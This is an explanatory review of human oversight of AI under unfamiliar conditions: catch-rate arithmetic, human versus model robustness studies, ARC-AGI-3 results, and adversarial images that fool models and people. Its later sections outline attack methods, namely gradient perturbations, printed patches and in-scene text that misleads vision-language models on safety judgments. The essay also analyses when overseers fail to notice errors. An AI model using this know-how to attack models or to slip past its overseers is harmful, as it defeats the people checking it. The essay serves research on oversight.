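# Human overseers as a safeguard when AI meets unfamiliar conditions

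## Distribution shift and the argument for a human overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a person, the overseer, the power to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Hospitals, armed forces and makers of self-driving cars use some version of it. Some reasons for having an overseer are moral or legal, because somebody should answer for the outcome. Another reason is safety. AI systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and a person with common sense and wider experience should catch such failures before they do much harm.

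The safety argument for a human overseer may well be right in some settings, but it depends on several factual claims about people and machines, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

### Why a test score holds only for similar cases

Most current AI systems are models, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values that developers set by training. To train a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, developers collect the records of past defendants, each with some features (age, earlier arrests) and a known outcome. Training software runs the records through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the values to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes a rule about age or arrests, so the model ends up with whatever numerical patterns fit the records. Some of those patterns reflect real causes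 and others are accidents of the dataset, but training does not separate them as long as both predict well.

Developers test a model on records they held back from training. They usually split the records at random, so the test set contains the same mix of cases as the training set. That mix, meaning the range and relative frequency of cases in the training data, is called the training distribution, P. The test score estimates how often the model is right on cases drawn from P. If the cases in real use come from a different distribution, Q, the score still estimates accuracy on P, and without further assumptions it gives no lower bound on accuracy on Q.

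Many experiments had found that people with AI help rarely outperform the AI alone. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) argue that splitting the data randomly into training and test sets favored the AI and left people little to add, because the AI was tested on examples similar to those it was trained on.

A difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Cases like those in the training data are in-distribution inputs, and cases unlike them are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Shift can arrive at once, when a hospital buys a new scanner, or build up over months of service, which engineers call data drift. It comes in at least three kinds:

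- Changed inputs. The cases look different, but the right answer for any given case stays what it was. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data held only older defendants and which then has to assess younger ones. There may be a perfectly stable relation between a young person's record and the chance of reoffending, but the model had no examples from which to learn it.
- A changed relation between input and answer. Suppose a model learned from clinic records of 2015 to 2019 how likely a patient with fever and a dry cough is to have influenza. In the spring of 2020 the same symptoms often meant COVID-19. No single patient looks unusual, so someone who checks the inputs for strangeness finds nothing.
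- Categories absent from training. A model that sorts photographs of skin into mole, melanoma and eczema has no output for ringworm. Given a picture of ringworm, it returns one of its three labels anyway.

If x is the input and y is the correct answer, the first kind of shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x), the second changes P(y | x), and the third adds values of y that did not appear in the training data.

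A model's confidence may stay high even when unfamiliar conditions cause it to fail. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified animals and everyday objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in pictures that look to people like static or wavy lines. This is a very clear example of a silent failure, an error that comes with no warning or request for help. The experimenters made the pictures to produce such errors, so the result shows that these failures are possible but not that they are common.

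### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A model can give the right answer on an input unlike anything in its training data, because the patterns it learned may still apply. It can also be wrong on ordinary inputs, and a model with 95% accuracy on its test set errs on one in-distribution case in twenty.

An overseer has to recognise when a case is unfamiliar, and also tell whether the model's output is wrong and what the right output would be. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 cases are familiar and 100 are not, and that the model is right on 95% of the familiar cases and 80% of the unfamiliar ones. It then makes 45 errors on familiar cases and 20 on unfamiliar ones. The error rate is four times as high on unfamiliar cases, but more than two thirds of all errors occur on familiar ones. An overseer who overruled the model on every unfamiliar case would reject 80 right answers along with the 20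 wrong ones.

### Three jobs for an overseer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer or less severe. In practice, oversight takes quite different forms.

One way to oversee a system is to approve each action before the system takes it, an arrangement often called "human in the loop". Scharre's example is C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets, artillery and mortars. Radars find and track the incoming round, and software marks off a zone around friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot.

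In another arrangement, called "human on the loop", the system acts unless the person monitoring it stops it. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that have such a mode, which is used because missiles and rockets can arrive faster than anyone can approve each shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the two arrangements to the American military categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

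An overseer may also have the job of taking over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence and hands them control. Gaube and colleagues call this handover, and add that the person needs enough awareness of the situation to make the transfer safe.

Some researchers do not count approval as oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, follow a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which an approver is just one component of the process that produces the output. If the approver routinely approves everything, nobody is overseeing that process. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because an organisation chart with a human in the loop doesn't show how much checking goes on.

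Overseers also differ in when they can intervene. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who reviewed logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and the 159 students of a statistics course. A tutor who spotted a bad explanation could not stop the student from reading it, and the tutor's feedback could at most improve later answers.

### The argument as its supporters make it

Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave one of the fullest statements of the argument. He grants that automation may outperform people under normal conditions, but he worries about what happens outside them.

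Engineers cannot test a complex system under every combination of conditions that it will face. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a known condition whose effect on the software had not shown up in testing. The jets ran ordinary software rather than a trained model, so the problem is older than machine learning. An automated system keeps following its programming outside the tested conditions because it cannot judge whether that programming suits the situation, a limitation Scharre calls brittleness. A fault in one weapon is probably present in every identical copy, and a fully autonomous weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. A person who must authorise each attack can stop it from continuing. Scharre compares this role to the circuit breakers that halt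 a stock exchange when prices fall too fast.

Scharre wants to limit damage potential, meaning how much harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. It depends on how dangerous the task is and on the time between failure and correction. A human overseer shortens that time. But he cautions that the overseer may learn of a failure only after it has happened, and then serves to limit the damage.

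Scharre's best-known case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a new warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would not consist of five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov recognized the false alarm because he knew how a nuclear war would plausibly begin, which the warning system did not measure. The example is striking, but people remember it because it ended well, and Scharre himself says nobody can know what Soviet headquarters would have done with a report of an attack.

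A more recent military version of the argument goes further. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that AI does well where conditions are structured, repeatable and rich in data, and that close ground combat is none of those things. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. On a city street, he thinks, they would still lack judgment, however much data and computing power they had. Yet the incident he describes, from Afghanistan in 2009, was a human error. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two American Rangers. He allows that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He concludes that machines should inform the decision and a person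 should make it, but in his own example an experienced leader with several agreeing sources still misread an unfamiliar scene.

Scharre's argument assumes only that present AI systems are brittle in ways that people are not. That is easier to defend than Ramos's claim that AI can never match human judgment, but more likely to become outdated. Scharre noted that a future general AI might in theory weigh the wider context and adapt to novel situations, in which case there would have to be a different reason for preferring the human.

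### The argument in law and military policy

The EU's AI Act turns a similar argument into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, those whose failure could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Its Article 14 aims oversight in particular at risks that remain after developers have met the Act's other requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the current text, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

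- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

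For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There may be exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, sets its start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

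American military policy is looser. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official explanation that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no fixed level of judgment applies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee included the same phrase in its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill. Britain and NATO use similar wording, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

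The Pentagon directive also requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its intended time, area and other constraints to end the attack or get further input from an operator. The weapon needs only a clock and a map to check the time and area. Recognizing that a target is unlike anything in the training data is much harder, and the rule helps with unfamiliar targets only to the extent that software can do this.

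### Four premises and some arithmetic

Put together, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. The overseer judges the unfamiliar case better than the model does.
2. The overseer notices that something is wrong.
3. The overseer can act in time.
4. The overseer does not override correct outputs too often.

Gaube and colleagues give a similar list, writing that a person who intervenes needs both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. Liu and colleagues state the hopeful hypothesis behind the first two premises, that people may be better at spotting a model's mistakes on out-of-distribution cases because shift may disturb human judgment less. Article 14 deals mostly with noticing and acting, and sets no general standard for how well the overseer must judge a case the AI system could not handle.

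The first three premises work as a chain. Take an error that distribution shift has caused. Let J mean that the overseer's own judgment of the case would be right, N that the overseer notices the problem, and T that the intervention comes in time. The chance of catching the error is

P(J and N and T) = P(J) × P(N | J) × P(T | J and N).

Suppose the three factors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, values invented for illustration. Their product is 0.28, so the overseer catches 28% of the errors that shift causes, even though no factor is below one half. The fourth premise is not part of the product because it concerns wrong overrides, which occur in cases the model had right. The harm from these overrides reduces the overseer's net benefit.

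The catch rate also cannot exceed the success rate of the least reliable step. Better training that raised judgment from 0.8 to 1.0 would lift the catch rate only to 35%, while raising noticing from 0.5 to 0.75 would lift it to 42%.

The formula is easy to misapply to real data. Each factor after the first is conditional, meaning it counts only the cases that got past the earlier steps, but experimenters usually measure each ability separately, over all cases. If 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 were measured separately, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. It is 50% if the overseer correctly judges, and reaches in time, every case they notice. It is zero if the 20% misjudged, the 50% unnoticed and the 30% reached too late are all different cases, because they add up to 100%. Some overlap between these failures seems likely, because an obvious anomaly is easier both to notice and to judge,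 and that would put the true rate above the product of the three numbers.

Which factor matters most also depends on the overseer's job. Someone who approves each action has time, because the machine waits, but may stop looking closely after many routine cases. Someone "on the loop", who monitors the machine and can intervene, may notice a problem but still react too slowly. Scharre writes that for an inattentive driver in dense motorway traffic, the steering wheel offers "merely the illusion of control". Someone who takes over on request gets no request when the machine fails silently.

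A low catch rate does not by itself refute Scharre's argument, because he worries mainly about repeated errors. If a faulty system makes the same mistake ten times and the overseer has an independent 28% chance of catching it each time, the chance of missing all ten is 0.72 to the tenth power, or about 4%. In practice, the chances are not independent. An overseer who lacked the knowledge to judge the first case probably lacks it for the second, which makes the 4% figure too low, although visible damage from the first mistake makes the next one easier to notice. If a single mistake is catastrophic, as it might have been in 1983, the overseer may not get another chance.

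## Do people judge unfamiliar inputs better than models do?

The first premise in the argument for a human overseer is that people judge unfamiliar cases better than the model does. This is easy to test in vision, because a researcher can distort a photograph by a measured amount and ask both a person and a model what it shows. These experiments don't cover images designed to fool a particular model, which are a separate problem.

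### Distorted photographs

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known image-recognition networks on twelve kinds of image change, including blur, noise, low contrast and rotation. Observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then picked one of 16 categories such as dog, chair or truck. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The networks had trained on ordinary photographs and chose from the same 16 categories. Most of the twelve experiments had only five or six observers, but each observer judged many pictures, for a total of 82,880 responses.

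People and networks did about equally well when the pictures lost or changed their colours. People were more accurate on all the other distortions, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur, noise and rotation. Under strong noise, one network, ResNet-152, labelled almost every picture a bottle.

The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on but did very badly on others. One network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It performed at chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount, although the two look much the same to a person. The human observers had never seen many of these exact distortions either, so practice can't explain their accuracy on them.

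By 2021 the result had partly reversed. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 observers on 17 sets of altered images. The largest gains came from more training data. Standard models had learned from about a million images, and some newer ones from 14 million to 940 million. One model trained on 14 million images exceeded average human accuracy across the 17 sets, and Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, did so by a wide margin. The leading models did better than people on twelve sets, including noise, low contrast and rotation, but worse on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another.

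The 200-millisecond time limit probably makes people look worse than they are. The researchers chose it to compare the networks with the fast first pass of human vision, and they note that people might do better with more time, which someone checking a medical scan would have.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the images were to the larger models. A distortion that is new to a network trained on a million photographs may be partly familiar to one trained on hundreds of millions from the web. Geirhos and colleagues think that CLIP's training set of 400 million images with accompanying text probably included more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than older networks' training sets did, though not the stranger distortions. To that extent, more data helped by making the test less unfamiliar. That benefits anyone using the model, but it doesn't show how the model would handle something absent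 from its training data.

### A second ImageNet

Few overseers will have to identify objects through salt-and-pepper noise, so a new set of ordinary photographs is a more realistic test. Most of these networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy dropped by 11% to 14% on it.

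For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues then spent a year measuring how accurate five trained people were on the old and new images. The five were equally accurate on both sets, while every model tested did worse on the new one. This is good evidence for Liu and colleagues' hypothesis that a shift disturbs people's judgment less than models', at least when the shift is this mild.

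People and models were closer in accuracy. The latest models in 2020 matched the best of the five people overall. On the 590 categories that are objects, people beat the best model by 4% on the old images and 10% on the new ones. This implies that the models did better on the other 410 categories. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, which is more than most people can tell apart.

Wrong labels cause some apparent model failures on such images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 36 models averaged 72% on the new ImageNet set but only 23% on the images that a screen had selected as difficult. On the difficult images whose labels human reviewers had confirmed, they scored 45%. These images were hard, but wrong labels had made the models look considerably worse than they were. Shankar and colleagues had 40,000 images relabelled before scoring, so wrong labels should affect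 their comparison less.

### Whether people and models err on the same cases

An overseer's value as a safeguard depends on how often they are right on the cases the model gets wrong. They do not need to be more accurate than the model overall, because two equally accurate judges may share all of their errors or none.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, to this question. They call it error consistency: how far two judges err on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Count the judges as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong, and let c_obs be the share of cases on which they agree. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

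c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It is 1 when the judges err on exactly the same cases, 0 when their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative when they overlap less.

Suppose a person and a model each judge 100 images and each get 80 right. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they share 12 of their 20 errors, each errs alone on 8 images, so they agree on 84. Then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. Other amounts of overlap work the same way:

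| Errors in common | Observed agreement | κ | Model errors the person gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 0 of 20 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 | 8 of 20 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 | 16 of 20 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 | 20 of 20 |

When the person and the model have the same accuracy p, the person is right on a fraction p(1 − κ) of the model's errors. This fraction is P(J), the first factor in the catch rate. At 80% accuracy, it can range from zero to one, depending on κ.

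When the person and the model disagree, someone still has to decide whose answer to accept. At κ = 0 they disagree on 32 images, and the person is right on 16 and the model on the other 16. An overseer who always imposed their own answer would get 80 right, the same as the model alone. Choosing correctly every time would raise the total to 96. Disagreement is a useful warning even if the overseer can't tell which answer is right, because the 32 disputed images include 16 of the model's 20 errors.

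Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency between people and sixteen standard networks in 2020. It was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, so a person was about as likely to be right on an image that a network got wrong as on any other image.

The networks, however, made very similar errors, more alike than those people made. This is a reason not to replace the human overseer with a second network, which would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. But the 2021 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues suggest that training data affects how many errors networks share more than their design does. Two networks of the same design trained on very different images shared fewer errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same images. A second model with different training data might therefore provide some of the independence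 that a person does.

### A common scale for difficulty

These comparisons have a weakness, which is that a given level of blur and a given level of noise may not be equally hard. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, went back to the human responses from 2021 and put 65 distortion settings on one scale. They converted people's accuracy to log-odds, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and then computed

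Δ = (mean on distorted images − mean on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images.

A setting with Δ = −3 lowers human performance by three times its normal spread. The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. OOD stands for "out of distribution", but here it means hard for people, so the scale doesn't measure how far an input lies outside a particular model's training data.

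On the easiest images, models typically beat people. As the images became harder, people still agreed with each other about which ones were difficult more than they agreed with almost any model. Human accuracy also varied less from one distortion to the next, whereas a model might do very well on one and very badly on another.

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, made the most human-like errors. Xu and colleagues tested versions of CLIP (2021) and BLIP (2022), so their ranking does not cover current multimodal models.

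They value human-like errors because such errors make a model more predictable. But by the p(1 − κ) rule, the more a model errs where people err, the fewer of its errors an overseer of equal accuracy can correct. This overlap already seems to be growing on some tasks. On the five image sets where people were ahead in 2021, the more accurate models also made more human-like errors. Models also became more accurate on the other twelve sets, but their errors did not become more human-like.

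### Games without instructions

Distorted pictures are a narrow kind of novelty. Supporters of human oversight usually have something broader in mind, such as Petrov working out that a report of five missiles made no sense. The ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to that. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. Designers had to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They also avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols so that general knowledge would help little.

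The score depends on efficiency. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a* actions, the model's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above the human level. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Its paper argued that AI reasoning remained tied to the knowledge a model had acquired in training, while human reasoning was not. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. Further results are in ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the standard software, in an article by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

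| Model | Standard software | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

There is some dispute over which column to believe. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher figure to the surrounding software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that agents do best when they remember what they have done. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard software is more useful for comparing different companies' models.

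ARC Prize says that "Humans can solve 100% of the environments", but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it. The human baseline for each level also excludes everyone who failed to complete that level, so a randomly chosen overseer would do worse than the baseline. ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. According to Constantin, ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

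A more serious objection is that the models may have practised on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best models scored about 3% on the previous test in the series, a set of static puzzles. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8% on it. The foundation suspects that developers' training data came to include many similar puzzles. It noticed Gemini 3 using the test's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. For ARC-AGI-3, it therefore published only 25 games and deliberately made the private ones different. That makes memorisation a less likely explanation of the new scores, but developers could still have trained on many invented games, which would make the private games less novel to the models than they look.

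### Where people still have an advantage

The answer depends largely on which model the person is overseeing. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October 2026, scored 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. People supervising models like these still have a large advantage in working out unfamiliar rules, much as people in 2018 had an advantage over networks trained only on clean photographs. That advantage may not last, since Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model running on a single graphics processor. But he built that system specifically for these puzzles and games, so the result does not show that a small model would adapt to another new task without similar engineering.

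On some tasks, people also have no advantage over models. In 11 of the 65 distortion settings that Xu and colleagues analysed, human accuracy was not reliably better than guessing. The images no longer held enough information for a person to use, so a human reviewer would add nothing. People are also ill-equipped to correct a model on fine distinctions they never learned, such as those between similar dog breeds. Specialists have learned such distinctions, but their skill may not carry over to a new situation.

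The best-supported human advantage over the strongest models is that people make different mistakes. The evidence comes mostly from image recognition and from models several years old, and the participants answered without seeing the model's answer. An overseer usually sees the model's answer first, which may pull their judgment toward it and make them more likely to repeat its mistakes.

The games also leave out much of what makes an unfamiliar situation hard. A player can try an action, watch the result and often undo it or restart the level. Petrov had a few minutes to judge one report and no way to experiment. Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that AI can learn new rules by trial and error at least as efficiently as most people, but they are much weaker evidence about how well it would make a single irreversible decision.

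## Inputs designed to fool models and whether they fool people

Someone who wants a model to fail can use an adversarial example instead of waiting for unfamiliar conditions. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Many of these alterations look to people like faint noise or are invisible to them, so a human overseer should help most with these inputs.

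### How a small change can flip an answer

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to alter an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The classifier takes in the red, green and blue values of every pixel and returns a probability for each category. Raising one pixel's red value by one level changes those probabilities very slightly. The gradient lists these small effects for every value in the image. Training uses gradients to adjust the network, but an attacker uses them to adjust the image, moving each value in whichever direction makes a wrong answer more likely. A limit, ε, usually keeps every value within a few levels of its original on a scale from 0 to 255.

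The change can be tiny because its effects add up. If gᵢ is the effect of value i on the wrong category's score, and every value moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score rises by roughly

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that changing any value by one level moves the score by 0.0001, an invented figure, and that ε is 2. An attacker who shifts every value in the right direction can then raise the score by about 30, which would usually change the answer. Random noise of the same size would raise the score at some values and lower it at others, so most of the effect would cancel, leaving a typical change of about 0.08. A network that copes well with random noise may therefore still fail against a change an attacker chose.

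In the best-known example, a tiny change to an image of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the change was smaller than one brightness level, so an ordinary image file could not store it. Such a small change would be of little use outdoors. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, note that slightly rotating or resizing an altered image usually restores the correct label.

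An attacker can also use a printed patch, which changes only one area of the image but can change it as much as necessary. The attacker optimises the patch over many viewpoints so that it still works when a camera sees it from a new angle. One such sticker, placed next to a banana, led networks to label the scene a toaster. The attacker doesn't always need a copy of the target model, because a picture that fools several networks will often fool another. Similar attacks exist against malware detectors and Go programs.

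Models that read text can be attacked more simply, with printed words placed in the scene, which a person looking at it could also read. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) describes such an attack on 12 vision-language models. Claude and GPT models were generally harder to influence than Gemini 2.5 Flash or the large Qwen3-VL, and tasks that required a safety judgment were among the easiest to disrupt.

### Brief glimpses and small nudges

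To test whether images altered to fool models also fool people, Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashing noise. They pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", to label each picture. The researchers had added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, then optimised each alteration against all ten at once. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, enough to see on the screen.

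Any added noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tried turning each alteration upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of noise the same but removed nearly all the effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. In another condition, neither of the two answers was correct. For example, people might have to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the category the alteration was aimed at more often than chance.

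The effect was modest. Veerabadran's team, which included all seven researchers from the 2018 paper, reports an experiment with the same participant numbers. In that experiment, the altered pictures raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. People with unlimited time generally weren't fooled. In an untimed cat-and-dog version, they got 13.5% of altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of controls, and some of that difference may be because the alterations covered parts of the animal.

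Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 levels, with no time limit and about 390 people in each of three experiments. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and had to say which looked more like a cat. At 2 levels, they gave the answer the attack intended on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A neural network that was not used to make the pictures gave the intended answer on 85.3% of trials. Averaged over all sizes of alteration, the human bias was about 5 to 7 percentage points.

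People share some of the networks' sensitivities, but these showed up only when people were asked an odd question that made the picture's obvious content irrelevant. Classifying a single altered picture is much closer to what an overseer does, and people made few errors at that task even at 16 levels.

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can guess the wrong answer a machine has given. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people. In one, participants saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. When choosing from all 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance. People also beat chance at guessing the network's labels for small patches in the corner of a photograph and for computer-rendered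 objects, such as an orange labelled a power drill.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) dispute this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They think the participants made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of options. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement with the machine fell to near chance. Even if Zhou and Firestone are right, their participants knew from the start that the machine had given a surprising answer, but an overseer would first have to find that out.

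### Attacks designed with hardened networks

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while it learns and teach it the right answers for the attacked pictures. This helps only partly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four hardened networks that were right on 71% to 80% of ordinary pictures but on only 42% to 62% under a strong attack limited to 4 levels.

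Image alterations designed with hardened networks also mislead people much more than those designed with ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Alterations designed with an ordinary network barely affected the answers. With alterations from a hardened network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

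The alterations could be fairly large. Gaziv and colleagues let an altered picture differ from the original by up to 30 on a measure where two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly, a difference of 30 comes to about 20 levels per pixel value, more than the 16-level maximum in the experiments where Veerabadran's participants compared two pictures. It is also debatable whether the participants were mistaken. If someone alters a picture of a dog until it looks like a cat, "cat" is a fair description of the picture. But an overseer who has to act on the scene will be as wrong as the network, because the camera was pointing at a dog.

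Hardening a model may therefore weaken oversight. Fooling the model takes a larger alteration, but one that succeeds is more likely to fool the overseer too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes something similar in a model whose perception seemed unusually close to people's. When alterations of up to 8 levels fooled the model, they "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well. This was an informal observation, not a controlled experiment.

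Reznik and colleagues, writing in November 2026, show that hardened networks are still far from matching human perception. They used an image generator to find pictures that one hardened network confidently put in one category and another network put in a different one. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, with no time limit. Each network matched an individual person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance. The majority view of the other participants matched that person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten viewers agreed.

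The search looked for bad cases for those four networks, so the figures don't measure how often they would disagree with people in ordinary use. Seventeen other hardened networks, which had no role in the search, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are also synthetic, so no answer could be checked against a real object. Still, the result fits with Gaziv's. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only on images close to natural photographs, so a network may share some human sensitivities there and categorize other images quite differently. A person therefore remains a partly independent check, even on a hardened model.

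### Recognising the object without noticing the tampering

People are not very good at spotting subtle tampering. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which people saw 50 pictures, half of them altered to fool vision-language models, and knew to look for alterations. They flagged 42% of the altered pictures when each pixel value could change by up to 16 levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8.

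An overseer doesn't always need to notice tampering to catch a model's error. Someone who sees a dog with the label "cat" can reject the label without knowing why it is wrong. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested six people on pictures with a geometric overlay, using the settings that had worked best against some of the models. They identified more than 93% of the objects at every difficulty level. Noticing the tampering becomes important when the overseer can't easily judge the content alone, as with a faint shadow on a medical scan.

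Attacks that aren't limited to small pixel changes seem easier to notice. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate pictures from six attacks that recoloured images or redrew them with an image generator, and people could perceive the alterations from all six. Zhou and Firestone conjecture that any attack that works through a physical sensor and across different models will tend to look to people like the thing it imitates. If so, a person watching the street could recognise the attacks most likely to work there.

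*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) deals with the reverse case, in which large alterations leave the model's answer unchanged. If people no longer recognized the original object in such a picture, an overseer who relied on their own perception would override a correct answer.

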